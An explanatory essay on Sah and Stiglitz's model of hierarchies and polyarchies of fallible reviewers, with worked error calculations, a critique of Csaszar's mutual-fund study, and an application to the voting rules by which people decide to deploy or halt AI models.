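# Hierarchy and Polyarchy: How Approval Rules Shape an Organisation's Mistakes, from Project Choice to Deploying and Halting AI Models

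## Fallible reviewers and the two kinds of error

In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every person in a chain approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. The economists Raaj Sah, then at Yale, and Joseph Stiglitz, then at Princeton, gave the words these meanings in the mid-1980s, in a series of papers about organisations whose members all make mistakes. They found that a hierarchy rejects more bad proposals than a polyarchy, but also more good ones. They had planned and market economies in mind, but the same simple models also apply to a bank's loan office, or to a company that has to decide whether to release an AI model and whether to switch off one that is already running.

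### Economic theory without mistakes

In May 1985, Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* took up an old argument about capitalism and socialism. The best-known formal result in that argument, the Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem, states that a competitive market economy is equivalent to a decentralised socialist economy that uses prices. Sah and Stiglitz objected that the theorem rests on models that leave out the most important differences between the two systems. Managers in those models don't need judgement, because they can look up the right technique for the going prices of labour and materials in a "book of blueprints". They never collect the wrong facts or misread the right ones, and information costs nothing.

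Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, credited the blueprint image to the economist Joan Robinson and made the same complaint about the Arrow-Debreu model, the standard mathematical description of a competitive economy. People in that model can disagree about how likely future events are, but no one's opinion counts as right or wrong, so it makes no difference who holds the deciding posts. Stiglitz granted that firms in the model choose under uncertainty, but they do so by maximising their value at prices the market already quotes for every contingency, which leaves no room for judgement.

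This complaint applies more to the formal models than to the debate as a whole. Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had argued decades earlier that planners could never know enough to plan well, which is a claim about fallibility. Sah and Stiglitz found that the debate lacked a model in which decision-makers err and different ways of organising them can be compared.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explain briefly in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* why approval rules would make no difference if reviewers never made mistakes. If two people never misjudge a project, each approves every project that would make money and rejects every project that would lose it, so requiring both to approve gives the same result as letting either one approve. The rule matters only when the two can disagree. If they want the same thing and face a yes-or-no question with a right answer, they disagree only when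 one of them is wrong.

This is why Sah and Stiglitz set the phrase "to err is human" against the book of blueprints. They studied what they called an organisation's *architecture*: who gathers which information, who passes what to whom, and who has the authority to decide. They did not expect to find the best one, and their Yale working paper compared the task to computer design, where engineers study how the available architectures behave because they can hardly hope to identify the best of all. Admirers of markets argued that a good idea gets many chances there, because if one firm turns it down another may take it up. Critics answered that a bad idea gets just as many chances. Sah and Stiglitz saw some truth in each view and asked when each consideration matters more. The *American Economic Review* published the final version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, in 1986, a year after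 the working paper.

They deliberately left incentives out of the basic models, in which everybody wants the organisation to do well and nobody shirks or takes bribes. Economists had already written a great deal about managers who shirk or take bribes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, argued that good motives would not be enough to prevent bad decisions anyway, because if they were, self-employed people would never make one.

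### What a reviewer does

A *reviewer* is anyone or anything that judges a proposal and votes for or against it, and is sometimes wrong. Sah and Stiglitz called this a "screen", and in a footnote they described it as a black box that flashes a light when it rates a project as good. The box could hold a person, a department or an automated test with a pass mark.

Sah attributed the errors partly to scarce time. A reviewer can extract only part of what matters from the facts in the time available, and taking longer often makes the decision worth less. Reviewers also have biases they do not notice. He gave the example of Robert Solow and George Stigler, two very able economists who could look at the same data on a narrow question and reach markedly different opinions.

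The basic model describes a reviewer with just two probabilities, p1 for approving a good proposal and p2 for approving a bad one. A perfect reviewer has a p1 of 1 and a p2 of 0. A reviewer who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both and is no use in any arrangement, so the models require p1 to be larger than p2. The two kinds of error can have different rates. For example, a reviewer with a p1 of 0.8 and a p2 of 0.3 rejects 20% of good proposals and approves 30% of bad ones.

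The assumption that a reviewer may pass on only "yes" or "no" is odd, since real reviewers write memos and argue. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) defended it in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* by arguing that people cannot share everything they know, or could not absorb it if they did, and that for their purposes it hardly matters which limit applies. Stiglitz used a computing term to make the point in his lecture, saying he could not give his audience a "dump" of what was on his brain. If reviewers could pool everything they know without difficulty, a group would amount to one better-informed reviewer, and its arrangement would again make no difference.

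The restriction on what reviewers can tell each other therefore affects the results, and it is extreme, as Sah and Stiglitz admitted. In their simplest model each reviewer sees a single number, which the reviewer could easily pass on. They ruled this out because the number stands for a judgement built from many impressions that the reviewer can't fully articulate. Three people in one room would soon break the rule, but it isn't obvious that they would decide better. Sah pointed to psychological work in which people who discuss the same data bend their readings towards the group's, even when they gain nothing by conforming and the group is wrong, so votes cast after a discussion may contain less information than votes cast separately.

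The *error correlation* (ρ) measures how strongly reviewers tend to be wrong on the same cases. It runs from 0, where one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, towards 1, where they all fail together. The basic models set ρ to 0. The benefit of a second opinion depends heavily on this assumption, which fails when two reviewers read the same misleading briefing.

### Omission and commission

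A proposal is *good* if going ahead with it has a positive expected value, all costs included, and *bad* if the expected value is negative. This doesn't depend on the proposer's intentions or on luck, so a good proposal can still turn out badly.

Reviewers can therefore make two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is doing something that should not have been done, such as accepting a bad project. An *error of omission* is failing to do something that should have been done, such as rejecting a good project. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) uses these names in a study of mutual funds, and they are much safer than the alternative.

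The alternative terms come from statistics. Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error, and Csaszar uses the same numbering alongside "omission" and "commission". In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true, so the labels depend on the starting hypothesis. If it is "this project is good", the labels match Sah and Stiglitz's. A drug trial starts from "this drug does nothing", so the Type I error is approving a useless drug. Authors who think about approvals in that second way reverse the labels, and a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily take a finding for its opposite. "Omission" and "commission" avoid this confusion because they don't depend on a starting hypothesis.

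Accepting a bad project is also easier to notice than rejecting a good one, because the failure causes losses and usually an inquiry. As Sah observed, an organisation has no record of how a rejected project would have turned out, and another firm that takes it up may change it or wait several years. Almost every large office-equipment company passed over photocopying when the technology became feasible, and they might never have learned that this was a mistake if Xerox had not taken it up. Nobody can work out a reviewer's p1 or p2 from the accepted projects alone, since both are shares of all the good or bad proposals the reviewer saw, including the rejected ones.

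Which error is worse depends on the share of proposals that are bad, and on how much good proposals gain and bad ones lose. In the 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number, the *stakes ratio* (β): the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones, if every proposal were approved. Suppose four in five proposals are good, and a bad one loses four times what a good one earns. The expected loss is 0.2 × 4 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 1, so β is 1, and an organisation that approved everything would break even. It would lose money if β were above 1. If β were below 1, it would make money even without reviewers, though good reviewers might help it make more.

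### Series, parallel and in between

Sah and Stiglitz borrowed their picture of the arrangements from electrical circuits. Current flows through two switches in series (one after the other) only if both are closed, but through two switches in parallel (side by side) if either is closed. If each switch is a reviewer and a closed switch is an approval, then reviewers in series form a hierarchy and reviewers in parallel form a polyarchy.

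The engineers Edward Moore and Claude Shannon had already proved in the 1950s that enough unreliable relays can form a circuit as reliable as one likes. Sah cited the theorem but dismissed it for practical purposes, because complete reliability would take infinitely many components and so cost an infinite amount.

Csaszar's example of a *hierarchy* is a venture capital firm that invests only if all three partners agree. No partner needs to be senior to the others. A company where staff advise but the chief executive alone decides is not a hierarchy in this sense, because it has only one reviewer, however many levels of management there are.

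Academic publishing as a whole is a *polyarchy*, because an author can send a paper to one journal after another and needs only one to accept it. Sah's example is the 1973 paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes on pricing financial derivatives, now a classic. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* both rejected it, but the latter reversed its decision and published it. Sah concluded that a profession with a single journal would have hindered innovation. The case doesn't quite fit the basic model, in which a reviewer sees each proposal only once, because the journal that published the paper had earlier rejected it. People also tell this story because it ended well, and nobody collects examples of the weak papers that get published through the same second chances.

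A *committee* lies between the two. Under a *k-of-n rule*, a proposal passes if at least k of the n reviewers approve it. A hiring panel of five that appoints a candidate on three votes uses a 3-of-5 rule. A committee passes the same proposals as a hierarchy when k equals n, which requires unanimity, and the same proposals as a polyarchy when k is 1. The workload differs, since every committee member reads every proposal, while a hierarchy stops at the first "no". If the reviewers stay the same, raising k always reduces errors of commission and increases errors of omission.

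### Deploying and halting an AI model

All of this assumes that a proposal without enough votes is rejected. Sah and Stiglitz called this the natural presumption, and mentioned the alternative, that a project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. The *default* is what happens when the required votes are not reached.

Deploying an AI model and halting one have different defaults. If a proposal to release a new model lacks the votes to pass, the model stays unreleased. If a proposal to switch off a model already in use lacks the votes, the model keeps running. Each decision has its own pair of errors.

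| Decision | Default | Error of commission | Error of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy a new model | The model stays unreleased | *Wrongful deployment*: releasing a dangerous model | *Needless refusal*: holding back a safe model |
| Halt a running model | The model keeps running | *Needless halt*: switching off a safe model | *Missed halt*: leaving a dangerous model on |

Here, "dangerous" means that a model's expected harm in use exceeds its expected benefit, and "safe" means the opposite. Real models, like real investments, do not divide so cleanly. The error that leaves a dangerous model in use is one of commission in the first row and one of omission in the second, so requiring many votes reduces the danger in the first decision and increases it in the second.

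The stakes ratio, β, must also be worked out separately for each row. For deployment, the bad proposals are releases of dangerous models, so β may be far above 1 if such a release could do enormous harm. For halting, the bad proposals are shutdowns of safe models. Such a shutdown typically means some lost service, while a warranted halt prevents all the harm the model would have done, so β for the same model may be far below 1. But β need not be that low, since switching off a safe model that a hospital relies on could also lead to deaths.

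## Two reviewers in series or in parallel

If two reviewers each independently approve a proposal with probability p, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability p². A polyarchy requires only one approval. The first reviewer approves with probability p, and the first rejects but the second approves with probability (1 − p)p, so a polyarchy accepts the proposal with probability p(2 − p). Sah and Stiglitz began their 1985 comparison with these two expressions.

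Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good proposals (p1 = 0.8) and 20% of bad ones (p2 = 0.2).

| Arrangement | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 4% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 36% |

The polyarchy accepts more good proposals and more bad ones than the hierarchy, whatever the numbers chosen. Its approval probability, p(2 − p), exceeds the hierarchy's, p², by 2p(1 − p), which is above zero for every p between 0 and 1. Sah and Stiglitz point out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the definition of good and bad doesn't matter, since the result holds for each individual proposal. The result does assume that reviewers judge in the same way under both arrangements.

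### What to do when the reviewers disagree

The polyarchy's extra acceptances may or may not be worth having. Let α be the share of proposals that are good, z1 the gain from a good one and z2 the loss from a bad one. For every proposal that comes in, the polyarchy earns an extra α·z1·2p1(1 − p1) from good projects and loses an extra (1 − α)·z2·2p2(1 − p2) on bad ones. The 2s cancel, so the hierarchy does better when

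α·z1·p1(1 − p1) < (1 − α)·z2·p2(1 − p2).

Sah and Stiglitz interpreted this condition by imagining that both reviewers judge every proposal at the same time. If the reviews are worth having, the organisation should accept proposals that both approve and reject those that both turn down. The two structures therefore differ only on proposals that split the reviewers, which a hierarchy rejects and a polyarchy accepts. A good proposal splits them with probability 2p1(1 − p1) and a bad one with probability 2p2(1 − p2), so the condition holds exactly when the disputed proposals, taken together, lose money.

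For example, take 100 proposals, half of them good, where a good one earns £1 million and a bad one loses £1 million. Each reviewer accepts a good proposal with probability p1 = 0.8 and a bad one with probability p2 = 0.3. On average, they disagree on 16 of the good proposals and 21 of the bad ones, so accepting all the disputed proposals would lose £5 million. The hierarchy accepts 32 good projects and 4.5 bad ones, and earns £27.5 million. The polyarchy accepts 48 good and 25.5 bad, and earns £22.5 million. If a bad project lost only £0.5 million, the disputed proposals would be worth £5.5 million, and the polyarchy would earn that much more than the hierarchy.

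A single reviewer would earn £25 million in the first version of the example, exactly halfway between the two arrangements. The result is always halfway because the two arrangements change the single reviewer's decisions by equal amounts on average. A second reviewer in series removes the proposals that the first approves and the second rejects, which on average are half of the disputed ones. A second reviewer in parallel adds the other half, which the first rejects and the second approves. If the disputed proposals lose money, removing half of them helps as much as adding half of them hurts. So a second reviewer, even an unpaid one, raises earnings in one arrangement and lowers them by the same amount in the other, unless the disputed proposals are worth exactly nothing.

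In a polyarchy, a second review is pointless only if the first reviewer has approved the project, because the second vote then can't change the decision. If the first reviewer has rejected it, the second review is the whole benefit of a polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) therefore put it too strongly when they write that there is no point in a second review if a disputed project deserves acceptance.

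The condition also compares the two arrangements only with each other, not with rejecting every project. When p1 is 0.8 and p2 is 0.3, two approvals multiply the odds that a proposal is good by about seven. If β, the stakes ratio, is above about 7, even the projects that both reviewers approve lose money on average. The hierarchy still beats the polyarchy in that case, but the organisation would do better to accept nothing.

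### Strict reviewers, lenient reviewers and better projects

Dividing the condition by α·z1 shows that the hierarchy does better when β is greater than p1(1 − p1) / [p2(1 − p2)].

| Reviewers | p1 | p2 | Hierarchy does better when β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Equally prone to both errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Very good at spotting bad projects | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16 |

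The best-known result in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* covers the case where good and bad projects are equally common and a bad one loses what a good one earns, so β is 1. In this case, the difference between the two sides of the condition is proportional to (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2). The first bracket is positive because p1 is larger than p2, so the polyarchy does better when p1 + p2 is below 1, or equivalently when the chance of rejecting a good project, 1 − p1, is larger than the chance of accepting a bad one, p2. Reviewers should therefore work in parallel if they mostly err by being too strict, and in series if they mostly err by being too lenient. Sah later described this as a choice between giving a project a second chance and putting a second hurdle in its way.

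When β is 1, two of the strict reviewers in the table working in parallel capture 56% of the gain a perfect organisation would make, but only 24% working in series. Two of the lenient reviewers capture 24% in parallel and 56% in series. One reviewer of either type captures 40%.

Sah and Stiglitz gave a further explanation in an April 1984 draft of the same article. p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Reviewers rarely disagree about a project that nearly everyone approves or nearly everyone rejects, so it makes little difference whether they review it in series or in parallel. A polyarchy therefore gains most when reviewers are unsure about good projects and sure about bad ones.

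Better projects favour the polyarchy. A larger share of good projects, a larger gain from each good one or a smaller loss from each bad one lowers β without changing the threshold. Sah and Stiglitz explain that a hierarchy's advantage lies in rejecting bad projects, which matters less when there are fewer of them or when they lose less.

Sah and Stiglitz warned in a footnote against relying on the result that a hierarchy does better when most projects are bad, because it holds the reviewers' standards fixed while the mix of projects changes. Reviewers who know that most proposals are bad will probably become stricter. In one example where reviewers choose their own standards, Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy does better when bad projects outnumber good ones.

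The result that better projects favour the polyarchy also weakens when projects come in all grades instead of two. If a moderately good project becomes excellent, each reviewer may approve it almost every time, so a second chance adds little and the polyarchy's lead can shrink. For projects of all grades, Sah and Stiglitz could prove the result only when every project is worth close to zero, so that none is obviously excellent or terrible.

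### Longer chains

With n reviewers, a chain accepts a proposal with probability pⁿ. A polyarchy rejects a proposal only if all n reviewers do, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table again uses reviewers with p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2.

| Reviewers | Hierarchy: good projects rejected | Hierarchy: bad projects accepted | Polyarchy: good projects rejected | Polyarchy: bad projects accepted |
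|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 67% |

A chain of five reviewers approves about 3 bad projects in 10,000 and rejects two thirds of the good ones. A polyarchy of five rejects about 3 good projects in 10,000 and approves two thirds of the bad ones. The figures are symmetric because each reviewer is as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one. With unequal error rates, the trade-off would be similar but not exactly symmetric.

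Adding reviewers to a chain changes the two errors at different rates. The second reviewer cuts the acceptance of bad projects from 20% to 4%, while the fifth cuts it only from 0.16% to 0.03% and rejects another 8% of all the good projects. Weighing the two changes shows that, for these reviewers, a second one in the chain is worth having only if β is above 1, a third only if it is above 4, a fourth above 16 and a fifth above 64. So if good and bad projects were equally common, a bad one would have to lose more than 64 times what a good one earns before the fifth reviewer improved the result, even if reviewing cost nothing. Sah and Stiglitz proved the general version in 1988: as the projects get better, the best chain gets shorter and the best polyarchy gets larger.

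The 0.03% figure also depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If all five made mistakes on the same cases, a bad project could get through nearly 20% of the time.

Neither arrangement looks attractive with this many reviewers, since each nearly eliminates one error by making the other very common. An intermediate rule, such as requiring three approvals out of five, can make both errors rarer than they are with a single reviewer. According to *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on hierarchies and polyarchies, organisations that use either one usually have a better rule available.

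### Is polyarchy the likelier winner?

Sah and Stiglitz at first leaned towards polyarchy. The abstract of their 1984 draft states that the conditions under which polyarchies do better "appear to be more plausible". They argued that unprofitable ideas are plentiful and profitable ones scarce, and that the worst project can lose far more than the best can earn.

In the two-type model, these assumptions favour the hierarchy because they make β large. Suppose one project in five is good and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns, so that β is 4. The conditions most favour the polyarchy when p1 is one half, where p1(1 − p1) reaches its maximum of 0.25. Even then, the polyarchy outperforms the hierarchy only if each reviewer approves fewer than 7% of bad projects.

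The draft's argument depends instead on a model with many grades of project, in which a reviewer's chance of approving a project rises linearly with its value. If the reviewer approves an average project less than half the time, a wider spread of projects favours the polyarchy, and so does a long tail of terrible ones. Reviewers nearly always reject a terrible project, so a second review rarely gets it approved, and for a given average, having a few terrible projects means that the rest are better.

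This works only if terrible projects look terrible to reviewers. The straight line guarantees that they do, because it gives the worst projects the lowest chance of approval. But a project that would lose a hundred times the usual amount and looks ordinary has the same p2 as any other bad project, so the polyarchy's extra chance of accepting it adds a large expected loss. Whether the conditions for polyarchy are plausible depends on whether disasters in the field more often look terrible or ordinary, and Sah and Stiglitz offered common experience on this point, not data.

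They seem to have become more careful, since the abstract of the May 1985 version omits the sentence about plausibility. In the text, they still suggest that a polyarchy is the better institution if unprofitable ideas outnumber profitable ones, but they base this on one worked example in which gains and losses are equal and reviewers choose their own standards.

The arrangement may also change which projects people propose, which Sah and Stiglitz considered in the 1984 draft. Suppose inventors can put their effort into good or bad projects and are paid only when a project is accepted. With a p1 of 0.8 and a p2 of 0.2, a good project is 16 times as likely as a bad one to pass a hierarchy of two, but less than 3 times as likely to pass a polyarchy. The hierarchy therefore gives inventors more reason to work on good projects. If inventors also earn a large enough fee for every project, accepted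 or not, they care more about the difference between the two chances than about the ratio. That difference is larger in a polyarchy if p1 + p2 is below 1, so a polyarchy of strict reviewers can attract the better projects. But a hierarchy accepts fewer projects, both good and bad, so it may have to pay inventors more for each accepted project to keep them working as hard.

Near the end of the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz remark that one organisation's decisions can affect how productive other organisations' projects are, and that such effects "may strengthen the case for hierarchy". They did not model this, but the condition above can include it. The harm that a bad project does to outsiders belongs in z2 along with the organisation's own loss, which raises β and favours the hierarchy. But benefits to outsiders belong in z1, so a good invention that other firms can copy strengthens the case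 for polyarchy. The remark therefore holds for fields where bad projects hurt outsiders more than good ones help them.

A second approval helps only if the reviewers take harm to others into account. Two reviewers who care only about their own firm's profit will both tend to approve a project that makes money by damaging somebody else. Their probability of approving such a project, p2, is close to their probability of approving a good one, p1. If each independently approves it with probability 0.8, it still passes both reviews with probability 0.64. When projects can harm others, what the reviewers are told to look for may matter more than how many of them there are.

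### Testing the model on mutual funds

Csaszar carried out the first large test of these predictions. Few organisations are suitable for such a test, because the researcher must know who had to agree, what the organisation turned down and how the rejected projects fared. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, nearly meet these requirements. American funds must report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which shares a fund bought and which it passed over, and can use share prices to see how both did afterwards.

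To find out who had to agree, he read the descriptions of fund management that the research firm Morningstar publishes. He separated funds with a single manager from those with several, and classed the latter as *decentralised* if each manager bought shares independently or *centralised* if they decided together. For example, he classed a fund in which two managers each ran half the portfolio as decentralised, and one in which a seven-person team vetted every purchase as centralised. A research assistant classified the funds separately and agreed with him in 96% of cases. He dropped the few funds that fitted none of the three classes. The sample had 609 funds, of which 324 had a single manager, 233 were centralised and 52 were decentralised. They made 153,457 purchases in the ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007.

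To measure mistakes, Csaszar defined each fund's universe as the shares it had held at any point in the last seven quarterly reports, and called a share good if its return in the following quarter was at least the average for that universe. A fund's commission error was the total loss on the bad shares it bought, and its omission error was the total gain on the good shares it didn't buy. Because raw totals would make large funds look worse than small ones, he drew 100,000 random portfolios for each fund, with the same number of shares from the same universe, and measured how many standard deviations the fund's error lay from the random average. A score of zero means that the fund did as well as chance.

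As Sah and Stiglitz would have expected, decentralised funds bought more shares than centralised ones and made smaller errors of omission but larger errors of commission.

| | Centralised | Single manager | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought per quarter, average | 15.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Omission score | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Commission score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The regressions control for fund size, parent firm size, exposure to market movements, and the type of share each fund buys. Csaszar writes that decentralised funds make 30 to 50% more purchases than centralised ones, but his figures imply a larger gap. The averages in the table differ by 64%, and his regression coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale, correspond to a difference of 72 to 91%.

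The effects on errors are smaller. Before any adjustment, decentralised funds scored 0.184 higher on commission errors than centralised ones. With all adjustments, the gap fell to 0.146, with a standard error of 0.073, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to one of about 0.29. Decentralised funds scored 0.161 lower on omission errors, with a similar margin of error. Funds with a single manager fell between the two on both errors, but the regressions could not reliably distinguish them from centralised funds. Together, the variables explained about 1% of the variation in commission errors and 2% in omission errors.

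Csaszar estimated by simulation that lowering an error score by 0.15 would raise a fund's annual return from, say, 10% to 11.3%. No type of fund gained this, because any type that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other. The two scores add up to roughly zero for all three types, so none of them beat random picking. He concluded that if every structure earns the same, funds should choose the cheapest. More than half of the funds had a single manager.

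Csaszar's scoring method makes the evidence on errors weaker than it looks. In the model, a polyarchy commits more errors of commission and fewer of omission because it accepts more projects. Csaszar's scores remove that difference by comparing each fund with random portfolios of the same size. Once the number of shares is fixed, every bad share a fund buys takes the place of a good one it could have bought, so the numbers of the two errors must rise and fall together. A fund can score high on one error and low on the other only if the shares it picks move further in both directions than the others in its universe, so that its bad picks lose more and its good picks gain more. The pattern in the table could therefore mean that decentralised funds buy more volatile shares. Adjusting for a fund's exposure to the whole market removes only part of this effect.

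Csaszar considered whether some unmeasured difference between funds could explain his results. He argued that managers want to beat a benchmark and have no reason to prefer one kind of error. He also found that a fund's structure had no effect on errors in selling, and fund managers told him that sales are semi-automatic, often triggered by a preset price or tax considerations. The lack of effect on selling counts against explanations such as better research staff, which should also improve sales. It doesn't rule out a preference for volatile shares, because managers with that preference could still sell by a fixed routine.

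The finding on purchases is the strongest support for the model, but it has a competing explanation. Several decentralised funds divide their money among managers who each fill a quota. In one of Csaszar's examples, three firms each pick ten shares. Such a fund holds more shares because it has three lists to fill, and nobody reconsiders a share that a colleague has rejected.

Stock picking is also extremely noisy. Csaszar saw this as an advantage, because an effect that shows up where returns are almost random should be larger elsewhere. But he judges decisions by their outcomes, while in the model a project is good or bad according to its expected value. If share prices already reflect most of what anyone knows, the shares a fund can choose from have similar prospects, and which ones do well over a single quarter is mostly luck. Much of what he counts as error would then be bad luck, which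 no approval rule can reduce.

Finally, the study compares different funds at one time, so it can't show what happens when a fund changes its structure. The funds chose their structures themselves, perhaps for reasons that also affect what they buy. Morningstar's descriptions date from December 2007, after the last purchase in the data. Where a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree, so some of the 233 centralised funds may not have required agreement. A before-and-after comparison would avoid most of these problems, but he found that only 4 of 500 funds changed their structure in 2007.

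## Why the same voting rule works differently for deploying and for halting

A rule that requires many votes for a change favours the status quo. Before release, the AI model is not in use, so the rule makes it harder to deploy. Once the model is running, each extra vote required for a halt makes it harder to stop, whether or not it is dangerous.

A mutual fund faces both situations. If its managers must agree before buying or selling, a doubtful share stays out of the portfolio if the fund doesn't own it and stays in if it does. Csaszar's funds are a poor test of the effect on selling, because many of their sales were semi-automatic.

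Special majority rules, which require more than a simple majority, are known to have a conservative bias. Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that the default can win with no votes in its favour, while any other option needs the full special majority. The default is usually the status quo, but they note that a rule can make any option the default. A project could therefore decide that a running model stops unless enough reviewers vote to keep it running.

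A unanimity rule favours whatever happens when voters disagree, and that bias needs a reason. Criminal courts that require unanimity to convict have one in the presumption of innocence. A project that requires unanimity both to deploy a model and to halt it in effect presumes the model unsafe before release and safe afterwards, and it may have no reason for the change.

The political theorist Brian Barry complained that the status quo often couldn't win a special majority either. Suppose three of five reviewers want to stop a model and the rule requires all five. The model stays on, although only two people want it on. One remedy is a symmetrical rule, which requires the same special majority for either option and declares a tie if neither reaches it. But Goodin and List prove that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike and also avoid ties when one option has more votes.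 The project must either run the model or not while the vote is tied, so it still needs a default.

### Five reviewers and four rules

Suppose five reviewers each recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe one 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each votes to release a model, or keep it running, if it seems safe, and to hold it back or stop it if it seems dangerous.

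If all five reviewers must approve a release, they form a hierarchy and let through 0.03% of dangerous models. If all five must instead agree to halt a running model, a dangerous one stops only when all five recognise it. Each reviewer does so with probability 0.8, so all five do with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the other 67% of dangerous models keep running.

| Rule | Dangerous models in use | Safe models out of use |
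|---|---|---|
| Deploy only if all five approve | 0.03% (wrongful deployment) | 67% (needless refusal) |
| Deploy if any one approves | 67% (wrongful deployment) | 0.03% (needless refusal) |
| Halt only if all five vote to halt | 67% (missed halt) | 0.03% (needless halt) |
| Halt if any one votes to halt | 0.03% (missed halt) | 67% (needless halt) |

Requiring reviewers to agree unanimously before halting a model protects only against switching off safe models, not against leaving dangerous ones running, so unanimity is not the careful choice for every grave decision. If any one reviewer can halt a model, the organisation almost never misses a dangerous one, but it switches off two thirds of the safe ones.

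### Turning halting votes into continuing votes

Suppose n reviewers all vote, and the project halts the model if at least m of them vote to halt. The model keeps running only if at most m − 1 vote to halt, which means at least n − m + 1 vote to continue. So halting on m of n votes is the same rule as requiring n − m + 1 votes to continue. With five reviewers, for example, halting on two votes means the model keeps running only if at least four vote to continue.

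A project can match its halting rule to its deployment rule. Suppose it deploys only when at least k of its n reviewers approve, because the risk is too high with fewer. If the stakes and the evidence are the same after release, the project should continue only while at least k reviewers are in favour. When m votes are enough to halt, continuing takes n − m + 1 votes in favour. Setting this equal to k gives m = n − k + 1, so the project should halt on n − k + 1 votes.

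Sah and Stiglitz model only a committee's decision to accept or reject a project, and they do not claim that the same voting rule works differently for deploying and for halting. That result follows from their model if reviewers judge a running AI model exactly as they judged it before release, and if the gain or loss from running it is the same as it was then.

For the same five reviewers, the matched rules are these.

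| Approvals needed to deploy | Votes needed to halt | Dangerous models in use | Safe models out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

The same vote threshold has the same effect on deploying and halting only when it is a simple majority of an odd-sized group. A project that requires four votes to deploy and four to halt approves 0.7% of the dangerous models it considers deploying, but fails to halt 26% of those it considers halting.

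The stakes ratio, β, supports the same conclusion. The loss from dangerous models and the gain from safe ones swap places in the ratio when the decision is about halting instead of deploying, so a β of 30 for deployment becomes 1/30 for halting. Sah and Stiglitz proved that the best number of votes for a committee to require rises with β. Other things equal, a project with good reason to require many approvals for a release therefore has the same reason to require few votes for a halt.

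The equivalence also covers rules that give some reviewers more weight than others. Reliability engineers call two systems *duals* if one works exactly when the other fails, and Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Oslo, show that the dual of a series system is a parallel one. They also work out a mixed case, which in approval terms is a project that deploys a model if its safety chief and at least one of two engineers approve. The dual rule halts the model if the safety chief votes to halt or if both engineers do, so the chief's veto over deployment becomes a power to halt the model alone.

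Makers of industrial safety equipment face this problem because the relays that can shut a machine down can also do so by mistake. Istec's *Explained*, a guide from a supplier of overspeed protection, describes the same wiring diagram as "one out of two" for safety and "two out of two" for availability. One working safety unit is enough to stop the machine, so it keeps running only if neither unit triggers a stop. An engineer who asks for "two out of two" without specifying safety or availability could get the opposite of what they wanted.

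Requiring both relays to operate before a shutdown makes false trips rarer, but Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* warns that it doubles the chance of a failure to stop. Doubling is a good approximation when failures are rare. If each relay fails 1% of the time, the pair fails 1.99% of the time. The article lists a two-out-of-three arrangement among the more advanced designs. By the formula above, this arrangement is its own dual, since 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

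### What changes after release

The matching rule assumes that stakes and evidence stay the same, but they usually change after a release. The table shows whether each change raises or lowers the best number of votes.

| Change | Votes needed to deploy | Votes needed to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping does harm, or users come to rely on the model | More | More |
| Reviewers have already approved the model once | No effect | More |
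| Use will reveal more than testing did | Fewer, if stopping is cheap | More, while the lesson is still to come |
| Evidence from use makes alarms more reliable | No effect | Fewer |
| Copies are beyond recall | More | More or unchanged |
| The project can quickly reverse a halt | Fewer | Fewer |

The cost of stopping affects both the decision to deploy and the decision to halt. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who can either block an activity at the outset or allow it, learn its true value, and then order the firm to undo it at a cost. The regulator gives that order only if the harm still to come exceeds the cost. Mildly harmful activities therefore continue, although the regulator would have blocked them if it had known their true value at the start.

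Suppose a model is equally likely to bring £1 million of benefit a year or cause £1.5 million of harm a year, that one year of use reveals which, and that it would then run for four more years. If the project could never stop it, releasing it would lose £1.25 million on average. If stopping were free, the project would lose £0.25 million on average in the first year and then have an even chance of a further £4 million, for an average gain of £1.75 million overall. Each £1 million of stopping cost reduces this gain by £0.5 million, so the model is worth releasing only if stopping costs less than £3.5 million. If stopping costs between £3.5 million and £6 million, the project shouldn't release the model, but should still stop it if somebody has released it and it proves harmful. Above £6 million, it is cheaper to leave a harmful model running.

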